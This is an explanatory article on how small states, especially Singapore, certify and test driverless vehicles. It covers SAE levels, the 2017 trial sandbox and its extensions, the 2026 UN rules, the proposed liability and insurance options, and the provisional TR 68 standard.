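# How small states certify and test autonomous vehicles

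## What certifying a driverless vehicle involves, and why size matters

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a motor vehicle that can do all the driving under stated conditions, with no person at the wheel. Certifying one means deciding, based on evidence, that it may use public roads. For ordinary cars, regulators have long split the work between two offices. One checks that the car's brakes, lights and structure meet the standards, and the other examines the person who wants to drive it. In an AV, the driver is a company's product that comes with the vehicle, and neither office has a settled way to examine such a driver.

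Every country that lets AVs onto its roads has this problem. Small states usually have fewer engineers to work on it, no large domestic car maker and a market that foreign companies can ignore. Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, has worked on the problem since 2014 and is the main case here. Its Land Transport Authority (LTA) authorises both trials and deployments.

### Levels, domains and operators

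Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineers' association that writes standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of automation, which differ in how the person and the machine divide the work. At Level 0 the person does everything. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed and a Level 2 system controls both, but at both levels the driver must watch the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when asked. A Level 4 system also handles its own failures, so nobody has to take over, but it works only under limited conditions. A Level 5 system has no such limit. Driverless taxis and shuttles are Level 4.

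An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle at Levels 3 to 5. It is distinct from the vehicle itself, and one company may supply the ADS for very different vehicles. WeRide, from Guangzhou, for example, has a bus at a Singapore resort and road sweepers downtown.

An automated driving system (ADS) has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which its maker intends it to drive. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. An approval means little without the ODD, because software that drives well on one route at noon may never have been tested on the next street in the rain.

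When a Level 4 system fails or reaches the edge of its ODD, it must bring the vehicle to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. The vehicle might turn on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and summon help, or it might just stop in its lane. Both satisfy the definition, but a regulator with busy roads may well want more than a stop in the lane.

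People remain involved in two roles. A safety operator sits on board, watches the vehicle and takes over when needed. In Punggol, the Singapore housing district where AV shuttles now run, the job includes giving feedback on the vehicle's performance and learning to drive with the wheel on the left, since Singapore's own cars have it on the right, according to CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026). A remote operator works from a control room. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, and the difference matters for approval. In remote assistance, the person only advises. For example, if a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, the assistant can see through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tell the ADS that it may drive on. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes, so safety depends on the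 radio link and on that person's skill. SAE International avoids the word "teleoperation" because people use it inconsistently. The LTA does use it, so the word alone does not show what a remote operator in Singapore may do.

A vehicle's level records the roles that its designers intended, though it is easy to misread as a grade of safety. The maker assigns the level, and SAE International notes that the information needed to assign it "cannot be empirically derived", because it depends on what the designers intended. A regulator therefore can't determine from track tests that a vehicle is Level 4, but it can look for evidence to support the maker's claim that nobody will need to intervene.

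### Forms of approval

Under type approval, a government authority must approve a vehicle model, based on tests and documents, before the maker can sell copies of it. The European Union works this way and has specific rules for the driving system of fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended those rules in March 2026. The United States relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that its vehicle meets federal safety standards and no agency examines the model first. If something is wrong, the regulator investigates and seeks recalls afterwards.

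Neither form was designed for vehicles still under development, so regulators use narrower instruments for them. A case-by-case permit names an operator, its vehicles and a place. In Singapore, for instance, applicants must propose the exact trial area, as the Land Transport Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles* explains. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited legal regime in which the regulator may waive ordinary rules for supervised trials. Singapore's 2017 trial rules are an example. Regulators often use the two together, with the sandbox making driverless trials lawful and the permit specifying who may run one and where.

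In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules consist of a UN Regulation under a 1958 treaty, whose parties recognise each other's type approvals, and a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, which suits countries where manufacturers self-certify. The car makers' international association told the forum that the outcome bridges the two regimes, according to session records in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

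The type-approval half of the new framework cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the framework to do so in about a month. Under a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the parties have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

### Judging the maker or judging the vehicle

Under any of these legal forms, the authority can choose what to examine. In process-based certification, it examines how the company designs, tests and runs its system. In capability-based certification, approval depends on how the vehicle performs in tests, not only on how the company built or documented it.

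The UN rules emphasise process. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and must keep monitoring its vehicles after sale. It also needs a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes as a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts rely more on these requirements than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, an engineer who worked on the rules, called the approach a departure from traditional vehicle regulation. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) still lists virtual, track and real-world tests, which the manufacturer conducts and includes in its safety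 case.

Singapore gives more weight to tests run by someone other than the maker. Every AV undergoes an assessment at CETRAN, a test centre at Nanyang Technological University, before it may use the roads. The Land Transport Authority's *Autonomous vehicles must pass safety test before being allowed in trial areas* (2018), a reply to a technology executive who had questioned AV driving tests in the press, states that an AV must pass a safety test before it enters a trial area. In a newsletter, the authority compares the test circuit to the one a learner drives to get a licence. Singapore is still a mixed case, because its assessors also review the applicant's documents and remote operations.

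A driving test is only partly useful as a model for certifying an ADS. A human test can be short and include almost no emergencies because the examiner can assume that a candidate who stops for one pedestrian will recognise the next, and doesn't want to die in a crash. An examiner can't make such assumptions about an ADS, which may handle every junction on the circuit and then stop for an empty bag. A licence also covers only one person, whereas software that passes may be installed across a whole fleet, along with any flaw it contains. The company can update that software a week after the test, so that the version on the road is no longer the one that passed. Developers may also tune a system to a known circuit, much as learners practise the test routes.

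The UN rules require an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, but how to define that level is unsettled. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), that would have each manufacturer explain how it works out the level, with allowance for national differences. Some may model a reference driver and others may specify behaviour, so two manufacturers could satisfy the same clause with different ideas of a competent driver.

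Process evidence has a different weakness. An auditor relies on the company's own account of tests that the company mostly chose, and needs enough expertise to judge whether a well-written safety case is also sound. Watching a vehicle at a junction takes less inside knowledge, but it reveals less about how the vehicle will behave at untested junctions. Which weakness is worse depends a good deal on who the regulator is.

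### What is different for a small state

"Small state" here means a small jurisdiction that runs its own vehicle approval. Some, such as Hong Kong and Dubai, are not sovereign but still decide which AVs may use their roads. The argument that size matters is based more on reasoning from circumstances than on measurement, and those circumstances suggest that being small helps in some ways and hinders in others.

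The most obvious handicap for a small state is that the driving software comes from abroad. Both companies that supply the Punggol shuttles are based in Guangzhou, according to Stomp's *First self-driving shuttles in Punggol to begin passenger service in 2026*. The people who wrote the code and many of the test records are therefore likely to be outside the regulator's jurisdiction. An authority in a car-making country can visit the engineers and may have dealt with the company for decades. A small state can ask for documents but is badly placed to check them. This is probably the best reason for such a state to run its own tests of what a vehicle can do.

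A small state could instead accept a foreign approval, which the UN treaty lets it do without building up the expertise to issue one. When Switzerland asked in January 2026 whether the new regulation's competence requirements would bind authorities that only receive an approval, the United Kingdom answered that they bind only the authorities that grant one. But an approval granted in Europe would not obviously cover local conditions elsewhere. In Singapore, for example, prototypes had to cope with local traffic rules, driver behaviour, road design and a tropical climate, according to MDDI's *Launch of CETRAN and Test Circuit at CleanTech Park* (2016), the launch announcement for the country's test centre.

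A small market also gives the regulator less bargaining power. China told the UN forum that its national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions, and no serious car maker will leave China over the extra work. But a company might well leave a country that will only buy a few hundred of its vehicles over similar demands. The left-hand-drive training in Punggol looks like a minor example of this weaker bargaining position, with the operators adapting to the imported vehicle.

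A small fleet also drives few kilometres, so it produces little statistical evidence of safety. The shuttles that Grab, a ride-hailing company, runs in Punggol had driven just over 25,000 km autonomously by late February 2026, according to the Land Transport Authority's *Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol Open for Public Rides* (2026). The agency told CNA that no AV incident in Singapore had injured anyone (*Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report*, 2026). This is weak evidence. If injuries happen at random at a steady rate, zero injuries in *n* kilometres shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/*n* per kilometre. For 25,000 km, that limit is about one injury every 8,300 km. A motorist who drove 15,000 km a year and injured someone every seven months would fall within it. The total has grown since February, but a handful of shuttles would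 need a very long time to match a good human record by distance alone, so a small state has to rely instead on designed tests or on the maker's records from larger countries.

Compactness, on the other hand, helps with certification. Singapore has one land transport regulator for the whole country, whereas the United States divides the work between a federal agency for vehicles and fifty states for drivers and traffic. Singapore's road network is dense and fairly uniform, so a two-hectare test site can reproduce the common road layouts and traffic schemes, and officials can assess a shuttle on the route it will serve. Dense traffic makes the driving harder, which slows approval but makes a pass more meaningful. The government also wants driverless vehicles because the country is short of land and manpower, the two key constraints that the transport ministry's top official names in MDDI's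 *Self-Driving Vehicles will Transform Singapore's Transport Landscape*. That motive makes it willing to pay for a test centre that its market alone would not justify.

The same motive is also cause for some concern, because an agency that both recruits and examines companies has an interest in their passing. In 2016 the LTA's chief executive hoped CETRAN would make Singapore attractive to companies seeking certification, and the agency's website still invites firms unsure about "regulatory challenges" to write in for help. Large countries have this conflict of interest too, but they tend to have a second agency or a rival state government with reason to object.

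### Singapore's programme in outline

- 2014: The authorities begin to study self-driving vehicles, as The Star's *Singapore aims to ramp up autonomous vehicle use* recalls, and the transport ministry forms a 17-member committee to guide the work. In October researchers hold a first public trial in two public gardens, according to Smart Nation's *Autonomous Vehicles*.
- 2015: Road trials begin at one-north, a business park. The research alliance SMART (2015) announces tests on a 6 km public route there from 12 October. (The LTA's chief executive later dated the one-north trials from 2014, in MDDI's *LTA to Launch Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Trials*, but the agency's later releases give 2015.)
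- 2016: nuTonomy becomes the first private company with approval for road tests at one-north. In August the government and the university launch CETRAN, at a time when no international standard for testing AVs exists.
- 2017: Rules for AV trials take effect under the Road Traffic Act, and the CETRAN test centre opens on 22 November.
- 2019: Singapore publishes TR 68, its provisional national standard for AVs. In October the LTA opens all of western Singapore to trial applications, in the Land Transport Authority's *Autonomous Vehicle Testbed to be Expanded to Western Singapore* (2019).
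- 2021: A revised TR 68 appears.
- 2026: Invited residents ride the Punggol shuttles from 12 January and the general public from 1 April. By 12 July more than 11,500 people have taken a ride, all of them free, according to the Land Transport Authority's *Service Enhancements to Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol* (2026). In December the LTA issues its first report on AV safety and deployment, which covers seven incidents.

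## The legal basis for trials and the Act meant to replace it

The Road Traffic Act, Singapore's main traffic statute, dates from 1961 and is based on the assumption that every vehicle has a human driver. The first driverless shuttle on the country's roads therefore needed an exemption. An order of January 2014 suspended certain provisions for one trial in one area, from 1 February 2014 to 31 January 2016, according to Legal Wires' *Road Traffic (INDUCT-NTU NAVIA Trial) (Exemption) Order 2014*. Writing a separate order for each trial becomes much less workable when several companies want to test at once.

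In February 2017 the government instead asked Parliament for a general power to regulate AVs. The amendments let the transport minister write rules for vehicles at SAE Levels 3 to 5 and change them quickly, because the technology was still developing. In *Opening Speech by Second Minister for Transport Ng Chee Meng*, Ng (2017) said that AVs "challenge the notion of human responsibility" on which road and criminal law rest, but he did not propose a new theory of responsibility. He thought widespread use was 10 to 15 years away.

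### What the law waives

The amended *Road Traffic Act 1961* (Singapore Statutes Online, 1961) covers two kinds of AV activity. An "approved trial" tests an AV or its technology on a road, and an "approved special use" uses an AV on a road for another purpose. Because of this second category, the regime could always accommodate a working service, despite its reputation as a sandbox for experiments.

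For either activity, the minister may lift provisions of the Road Traffic Act and of four other statutes, including those on bus services and compulsory motor insurance. A company that breaks a condition of its exemption loses the exemption for as long as the breach lasts, and prosecutors can then charge it under the provisions it was exempt from.

The details are in the *Road Traffic (Autonomous Motor Vehicles) Rules 2017* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2017). The ministry signed these Rules on 23 August 2017, and they took effect the next day. Parliament did not vote on them because the Act only requires the minister to present such rules to Parliament after publication.

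The Rules waive less than the Act permits. The Act already allows an approved AV on the road despite the section enforcing ordinary construction and equipment standards. The Rules add an exemption from registration and related taxes, and charge a flat road tax of S$30 a day or S$1,600 a year. They do not change a driver's duties, although the Act lets the minister modify them and Ng had named them as the problem.

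In practice, the safety operator was treated as the responsible driver. Khor (2021), in *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Transport and Sustainability*, told Parliament that safety drivers in AVs have the same responsibility for safe driving as the drivers of ordinary vehicles. With no operator on board, it is not obvious who would bear the driver's legal duties, which is probably the strongest legal reason for a new Act.

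### Who authorises a trial, and on what conditions

The LTA decides each application. The applicant describes the vehicles, the driving system and the purpose, and supplies documents stating that the vehicle is safe for the intended use. The LTA charges $27 per vehicle and may attach any conditions it thinks fit. The Rules give examples: a geographical area, a safety driver in the seat, a safety operator who monitors the vehicle, a ban on passengers, or a ban on charging for rides.

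These are only examples, and nothing in the Rules requires a person on board. When Khor told Parliament in 2021 that every trial vehicle must carry a safety driver, she was describing the LTA's policy. The LTA can therefore allow a vehicle to run empty by changing a condition, without new legislation. A company that wants the change must supply evidence that it will not compromise safe operation, and the LTA can order a demonstration, an inspection or tests by any body it chooses. This power is the legal basis for the staged assessments.

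The Rules name no test centre, technical standard or pass mark. This let Singapore start trials before it had a standard, and it lets the LTA tighten a test without going back to the minister. But it also means an outsider can't learn from the law what a vehicle must do to be approved. The Act allows the Rules to require a public notice of each trial's area, dates and participants, but they don't, although the LTA could require one as a condition. The minister must also take reasonable steps to protect commercially sensitive information when a company asks.

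Every operator needs liability insurance that covers death, injury and property damage arising from the vehicle's use, from an insurer lawfully doing business in Singapore. If a company has made reasonable efforts to buy this insurance and failed, the LTA may instead accept a deposit of at least $1.5 million, which it can use to pay court awards and settlements. The company must top up the deposit within 14 days of any payment. Allowing a deposit was sensible in 2017, when insurers had no claims history for AVs, but a single catastrophic injury could use up much of it.

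Each vehicle also carries a data recorder, which must run whether or not the driving system is on. It stores the time, position, speed, sensor data, video from inside and outside the vehicle, the driving mode and each time the operator overrode the system. The company must keep the data unedited for at least three years and send it to the LTA on request, in real time if asked. The mode and override records are the most useful for assigning blame, because they show whether a person or the software was driving. Position and speed need only be recorded twice a second. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers about seven metres between readings, so an investigator would have to reconstruct the last moment before a crash from the video and sensor data.

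The fines are small for a ride-hailing company. Running a trial without insurance carries a fine of at most $1,000 for a first offence, and editing recorder data carries at most $5,000, although the Act would allow $10,000. The LTA's main leverage is its power to suspend or cancel an authorisation. It may do so whenever it believes a trial no longer serves the public interest, and on that ground it need not give the company time to respond first. It may also refuse an extension without giving reasons. Appeals against cancellation go to the minister, whose decision is final.

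This arrangement suits a small state in some respects, because one agency with broad discretion needs fewer lawyers and can act in days. But the company depends heavily on the agency's goodwill, and the public must rely on the agency's judgement with few published criteria to check it against.

### An end date that keeps moving

The sandbox was meant to be temporary. The Land Transport Authority's *Amendments to the RTA* gives its original term as August 2017 to August 2022. Ng had told Parliament that after five years, the ministry would consider permanent legislation or return to ask for more time.

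Parliament of Singapore's *Road Traffic (Amendment) Bill* (2021) extended the section and its rules to 24 August 2027. Khor justified the extension by saying that fully autonomous transport remained a long-term aspiration and companies needed to continue their research. She also said it would support a large pilot of autonomous buses and shuttles in Punggol and two other districts.

A second extension came before Parliament on 8 September 2026. Clause 58 of the Parliament of Singapore's *Land Transport and Related Matters (No. 2) Bill* (2026) would move the end date to 31 December 2028. The extension is meant to let current deployments continue without disruption until broader legislation is ready, according to the Ministry of Transport's *First Reading of Land Transport and Related Matters (No. 2) Bill* (2026). The ministry scheduled the debate for October. On 7 October, AsiaOne's *Singapore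 moves to crack down on illegal ride-hailing, non-compliant mobility devices* (2026) covered other measures in the same package. Whether Parliament passed the Bill is unconfirmed, so 24 August 2027 is still the safer end date to rely on.

With the second extension, the five-year sandbox would last more than eleven years.

The argument for a time limit is that nobody in 2017 knew what a good AV law would contain. *Adaptive and experimental governance in the implementation of autonomous vehicles* (Tan and Taeihagh, 2019) uses Singapore as a case study of a government that regulates by experiment and adjusts as it learns. An expiry date supports this approach because it obliges the minister to come back and explain what the government has learned. There is some evidence that it worked. In the 2021 debate, which might not have happened without the expiry date, a member of Parliament, Poh Li San,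 pressed Khor on liability and insurance. Khor replied that the ministry was working with lawyers and insurers on how to assign liability. The 2026 consultation covers the same question, though five years is a long time to wait for it.

An expiry date constrains a government only if it could let the regime expire. A lapse in 2022 would have stopped research trials and a few small services, but a lapse in 2027 would take shuttles off the road in a district where residents ride them. The ministry now cites the need to keep those services running as its reason for an extension. Every new deployment makes the next extension harder to refuse. The extension also gets little scrutiny because it is one clause in a long Bill about scrapped cars, electric-vehicle chargers, e-bike batteries and illegal taxis.

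Some critics have the opposite worry, that a long sandbox will keep vehicles in trials indefinitely. In *Speech by Louis Chua on accelerating autonomous vehicle rollout*, Chua, an opposition member of Parliament, complained that the programme was still in its trial phase after 12 years, while bus companies struggled to hire drivers. He asked the ministry for numerical targets and wanted legislation that promotes public use.

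Both complaints arise because the time limit applies to the whole legal regime, when it would make more sense to limit what each operator may do under it. A rule that any service carrying the public for, say, two years must move to a full licence would have separated research from routine operation and let the sandbox stay open for newcomers. So far, the expiry date has prompted reviews but has not ended the sandbox. The latest extension looks different from the first because it adds 16 months instead of five years, and a replacement is being prepared. According to Berita Harian's *Kenderaan Berautonomi* (2026), the minister of state for transport, Baey Yam Keng, still aimed in October to introduce the AV law in 2027. An end date of December 2028 would leave at least a year to pass the law and move existing operators onto it.

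### A second sandbox, for public paths

The same Bill would create a separate sandbox for footpaths, cycling paths and other public paths. A different statute, the Active Mobility Act 2017, governs these paths. That Act treats delivery robots and driverless sweepers as motor vehicles and bars them from paths, so anyone who wants to use one there must apply to the Land Transport Authority for an individual exemption. The ministry intends the sandbox mainly for robots such as sweepers, and it would last until 30 September 2031.

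Officials modelled the Bill on the road sandbox, but it has features the older regime lacks. One is the approved testbed, an area of public land where several AVs may operate. Only the public authority that manages the land may run a testbed, so a town or parks agency would be responsible for the robots it admits. The Bill would also let the minister allow prescribed types of AV onto paths outside any trial, special use or testbed. This would partly replace permits for named operators with general permission for a class of machine, which makes sense for a slow sweeper but would be much bolder for a bus.

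The Bill's insurance provision is stricter, as it would let the minister require liability insurance for path vehicles without the alternative of a deposit. By 2026, officials presumably expected such cover to be available.

### Four responsible parties

The Ministry of Transport's *Launch of Public Consultation on Singapore's Legislative Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) invited comments on a replacement law from 4 May to 30 June 2026. The proposals cover vehicles at Levels 4 and 5, with a separate chapter on Level 3. They divide responsibility among the entity in charge of the AV technology, the fleet operator, the safety operator on board and the remote operator. In Punggol, Grab would presumably count as a fleet operator, and the Guangzhou company behind its driving system as the entity in charge of the technology.

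According to *MOT Consults on Proposed Legislative Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Rajah & Tann, the general idea is that responsibility should shift from individuals to companies as people lose control over the driving. The ministry therefore distinguishes testing from full commercial deployment. During testing, a safety operator will often be on board. If the system prompts the operator to take over, and the operator's action or inaction then causes an accident, the ordinary traffic offences apply. In full commercial deployment, each party has duties set by the regime and can lose its licence for neglecting them.

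The testing rule seems fair to an operator who ignores a warning. The operator's liability is less clear when the software makes a mistake without asking for help, such as failing to see a pedestrian. Under Khor's 2021 statement, the safety operator would be responsible, like any driver. The new proposal ties the operator's liability to a request from the system, so it could be read more leniently. The Act ought to settle this, because silent errors are the ones an operator is least likely to catch after watching a competent machine for hours.

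The boundary between the phases also needs a definition. A shuttle that carries the public free of charge, on a fixed route, with an operator on board has features of both. If the company decides when testing ends, it can choose which rules apply to its staff.

The handover is the problem at Level 3, because the driver may lawfully be paying attention to something else when the request to take over comes. The ministry asked who should be liable for an accident that happens after the request but before the driver regains control. It also asked for views on data and cybersecurity rules, and listed existing international standards on software updates and functional safety as possible requirements.

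The proposed licence for the technology entity is the most significant change for a country that imports its driving software. The current Rules regulate whoever holds the authorisation. If that is a local operator, the LTA can suspend its service but has no direct power over the foreign developer who can correct faults in the software. A licence would give the LTA that power. The ministry proposes requiring it in addition to approval of the vehicle model, so the company and its product would be checked separately. It also proposes criminal offences, including one for supplying a defective AV or defective software.

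### One crash under three insurance options

Accidents involving AVs in the sandbox currently go through Singapore's ordinary motor insurance system, which is based on fault. Insurers divide the cost using a guide from the State Courts or the Barometer of Liability Agreement. This can take a long time when the parties dispute the facts, and the ministry expects AVs to produce harder disputes. It offered three options.

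Option A keeps the present system but sets a deadline for the AV's insurer to pay undisputed claims. Under Option B, the AV's insurer pays in full if the AV caused the accident, then recovers money from anyone else at fault. Option C is a no-fault scheme in which the AV's insurer always pays and recovers nothing.

To see the difference, suppose a van pulls out in front of a driverless shuttle. The shuttle brakes late, swerves and hits a cyclist, who has done nothing wrong and suffers $100,000 in losses. After a long investigation, the parties would agree that the van driver was 30% at fault and the shuttle's side 70%, because the software had classified the van as parked.

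| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cyclist must establish | Who was at fault, if anyone disputes it | That the shuttle caused the accident | That the shuttle was involved |
| When payment comes | By the deadline if undisputed, otherwise after a settlement or judgment | Before the insurers settle their shares | Promptly |
| What the shuttle's insurer recovers from the van's insurer | Nothing, as each pays its own share | $30,000 | Nothing |
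| Final cost to the shuttle's insurer | $70,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 |

Options A and B end with the same bill, but they differ in who has to wait for the money and who bears the risk if somebody fails to pay. Under Option A, the deadline would probably not help this cyclist, since the shuttle's insurer has a strong incentive to blame the van. Under Option B, the cyclist gets the money first and the insurers argue afterwards. If the van is uninsured, the shuttle's insurer may have to pay the whole $100,000.

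It may also want to recover some of its $70,000 from the company that wrote the software, but that company may have no assets in Singapore, and proving a software defect is expensive. Rajah & Tann give the difficulty of recovery as the main drawback of Option B, because insurers may raise premiums to cover it. This is a real cost for a small state that imports its driving systems. The Act could reduce it by requiring technology suppliers to keep insurance or assets in the country.

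Option B also depends on what "caused" means. If it is enough that the shuttle struck the cyclist, payment will be quick. If the insurer can argue that the van was the true cause, the parties will in effect still be disputing fault, and Option B will work much like Option A.

Option C avoids that argument, but the van driver's insurer pays nothing even though the van driver was partly at fault. On its plainest reading, Option C would even cover the damage to the van. The ministry worries that people would take less care around AVs, or stage accidents with them, until premiums became exorbitant or insurers refused to cover AVs. It is uncertain whether drivers would behave this way, but the cameras that every AV carries should make staging a crash unusually risky.

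### What the lawyers replied

The Singapore Academy of Law (2026), a membership body for the legal profession, held a roundtable on the proposals on 19 May. The sixteen participants specialised either in personal injury and insurance or in data protection and cybersecurity. The academy's submission reports their views, not its own.

The personal injury lawyers argued that an injured person should not have to work out whether the sensor supplier, the software company or the fleet operator was to blame, especially when some of these companies have no presence in Singapore. They wanted the victim to have one insured party to claim against, with the companies dividing the cost among themselves later. Most of these lawyers chose the fleet operator, though not everyone on the data side agreed that victims should claim against the operator first.

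They preferred Option B, which would keep AVs within the existing motor insurance system. In their version, the victim would need to prove only that the AV caused the injury, whether the fault was a bug, a worn part or a hack. Contributory negligence would still count, so a cyclist who had ridden through a red light would receive less compensation. Because the victim would have so little to prove, most of them saw no need for a legal presumption in the victim's favour.

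The lawyers firmly opposed Option C because they expected fraud, carelessness and unsustainable premiums, but their submission gives no data for this. They may not be neutral about abolishing fault, since arguing about it is part of their work, although their reasons are close to the ministry's own. Their position is also closer to no-fault than it sounds, because a victim would only have to show that the AV caused the injury, not that the AV's side was at fault. They want to keep fault as the basis for dividing the cost afterwards. This seems a reasonable compromise, since it pays the victim early and still gives the van driver a reason to look before pulling out.

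The ministry is considering whether large operators could insure themselves. The personal injury lawyers also feared that a foreign company would set up a thinly funded local subsidiary and close it after a serious accident. They wanted every AV to be covered by a licensed insurer before it goes on the road. They also wanted to stop insurers from refusing a claim on the grounds that defective software or a cyberattack caused the accident. The cybersecurity lawyers warned that such risks may be difficult, though not impossible, to insure.

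The roundtable did not agree on whether to license the technology provider. Some participants thought the licence unnecessary, because AVs will run in managed fleets and the fleet operator can choose its supplier and control maintenance by contract. Singapore already regulates telecommunications and critical computer systems mainly through their operators. But contractual control depends on the operator's bargaining power, and an operator with a few dozen shuttles may get only the supplier's standard contract and little access to the code. A regulator that could withdraw the supplier's licence would be more likely to get answers, if the supplier cares enough about the Singapore market to keep the licence.

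One participant objected to the offence of supplying defective software. Developers patch software all the time, and each patch could serve as evidence that the previous version was defective, so nearly every supplier would be at risk of prosecution. The participant thought criminal penalties were more defensible for long delays in fixing a serious defect, particularly where a fleet operator knew that a fix existed and somebody was hurt. Penalizing delay also seems better for safety, since developers have a reason to put off a patch if they fear it will be used as evidence against them.

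The other objection to the licence was that the public might take it as an assurance that all of the company's vehicles are safe, and that a crash would then damage confidence in both the company and the regulator. Every form of approval carries this risk, including a pass on the test circuit. An approval that specifies the vehicle, the software version, the route and the conditions is harder to misread than one that names only a company. If Singapore does license technology providers, it would do well to publish those details alongside the licence. The present Rules do not require this.

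## Writing a technical standard for machine drivers

The 2017 Rules let the LTA demand evidence that an AV is safe, but they do not define safe driving. Singapore has tried to define it in Technical Reference 68 (TR 68), a provisional national standard whose four parts total 430 pages in the current edition.

### Who wrote it

Enterprise Singapore, which oversees national standards, published the first edition on 31 January 2019, after about a year of drafting. Four working groups handled vehicle behaviour, functional safety, cybersecurity and data formats. Their members came from AV companies, research institutions, universities and government agencies, according to the Land Transport Authority's *Singapore Develops Provisional National Standards to Guide Development of Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). Aptiv, which was developing AVs at the time, contributed. TÜV SÜD, a German inspection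 company, supplied experts to three of the four groups, according to the trade report *TÜV SÜD involved in Singapore autonomous vehicle standards development*.

Four working groups revised the text between March 2020 and July 2021. An annex from the Land Transport Authority (2021) lists 28 organisations whose experts took part, including the traffic police, two public transport operators, an insurer and CETRAN. None is from Guangzhou, where both suppliers of the shuttles now carrying passengers in Punggol are based, so the suppliers apparently did not contribute to the guidelines.

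A developer that helps write its own test has a reason to keep it easy, and an inspection company has a reason to want more inspections. Singapore openly accepted both risks, and Enterprise Singapore even hoped TR 68 would help build a local testing and certification industry. A small state has few ways to get a standard within a year without help from developers and inspection companies, because they employ most of the engineers who understand the subject.

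### What the four parts cover

Part 1, on basic behaviour, is mainly for the developer of the driving software. It covers how an AV should deal with other vehicles, read signs and signals, and communicate with its occupants and people outside, according to the Singapore Standards Council's *TR 68-1:2021* (2021). It also deals with "non-transferable rules", presumably those that make sense only for a human driver, such as Singapore's ban on holding a phone at the wheel. According to Connected Automated Driving, a European online catalogue of standards, the 2019 edition linked its provisions to numbered items in the Basic Theory of Driving and the Final Theory of Driving, the handbooks for human drivers. The 2021 revision changed the guidance on lane changes, overtaking and pedestrian crossings.

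Part 2 of the standard, the Singapore Standards Council's *TR 68-2:2021* (2021), covers safety and applies to three kinds of company: the developer, the system integrator that combines the driving system with a vehicle, and the operator that runs the service. Each should be a competent organisation with trained staff and a quality management system. The provisions are the same for a purpose-built shuttle and for an ordinary bus with sensors added. Under the 2021 revision, the developer should also decide in advance which faults a vehicle may keep driving with and which need repair before it goes out again. The Land Transport Authority announced that the revision also added guidance on machine learning.

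Part 3 has two tiers of protection against cyberattacks. In the first, developers and operators manage security themselves, from design to the end of the vehicle's life. In the second, an independent assessor reviews the system, looks for ways to break in and tests them. The Singapore Standards Council's *TR 68-3:2021* (2021) describes the main tasks as identifying attack surfaces and threat scenarios and testing the vehicle's security. In the 2019 edition, the assessment did not cover the physical results of an attack, which fell under Part 2. If a hacker can make a shuttle's cameras show a clear road, the Part 3 assessment should find the weakness, but the resulting crash falls under Part 2. Someone needs to check that the two assessments fit together, and the integrator seems best placed to do it.

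Part 4, the Singapore Standards Council's *TR 68-4:2021* (2021), is the longest at 175 pages and has the least to do with how a vehicle drives. It sets common data formats for the on-board recorder, accident investigations, insurance disputes, digital maps and messages between vehicles and their surroundings. The developer and integrator do most of the work, since they must build systems that record data in these formats. The operator benefits if it later buys vehicles from a second supplier. Part 4 does not require anyone to share data; an operator's duty to hand over recordings comes from the 2017 Rules. It also does not cover privacy, data ownership or over-the-air software updates.

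### Guidelines without legal force

Enterprise Singapore classes a Technical Reference as a "pre-standard". After a review, the agency can update, confirm or withdraw it, or raise it to a full Singapore Standard. The reference on electric-vehicle charging became a full standard in April 2026, as TechNode Global reported, but TR 68 is still provisional after nearly eight years.

When TR 68 first appeared, the motoring magazine Torque quoted Marcelo Ang, a robotics professor in Singapore, as saying that the guidelines were "not rules yet" but could become a basis for regulation. In May 2026 a member of Parliament, Alex Yeo, asked whether the government would strengthen TR 68, or introduce formal standards for AI decision-making, before the first commercial AVs. The acting transport minister, Jeffrey Siow, replied that TR 68 "serves as guidelines", was last updated in 2021 and is under review.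 Meanwhile, deployments continue under the existing authorisation regime, according to the Ministry of Transport's *LTA's Quantifiable Safety Metrics and AV Standards Governing AI Decision-Making* (2026).

A company therefore does not break the law merely by departing from TR 68, and complying with all of it does not entitle the company to run a vehicle. The LTA could make a clause binding by making it a condition of an authorisation. But it does not have to publish its conditions, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of TR 68 is binding in practice.

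ISO's *Smart community infrastructures* (2022), a standard for AV transport services, states that all four parts of TR 68 "shall be applied" when validating the vehicles. ISO standards are voluntary, like TR 68 itself, but a city that wrote this one into a contract would apply TR 68 more strictly than Singapore does.

The current review would extend the series to seven parts. In October 2025, Enterprise Singapore (2025) invited comments on three additions: how an AV signals to people outside it, how robots should behave on footpaths and in other public areas, and how remote operation should work. The agency did not release drafts then. The Singapore Standards Council's listing for the review, *Draft TR 68-3:2021* (2021), also mentions public paths and remote operation as reasons for reopening the cybersecurity part.

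The part on remote operation is the most urgent, because Singapore intends to take the safety operator off the vehicle and it would be better to have this guidance before that happens. This part would distinguish remote driving from remote assistance and set out how a vehicle switches between modes.

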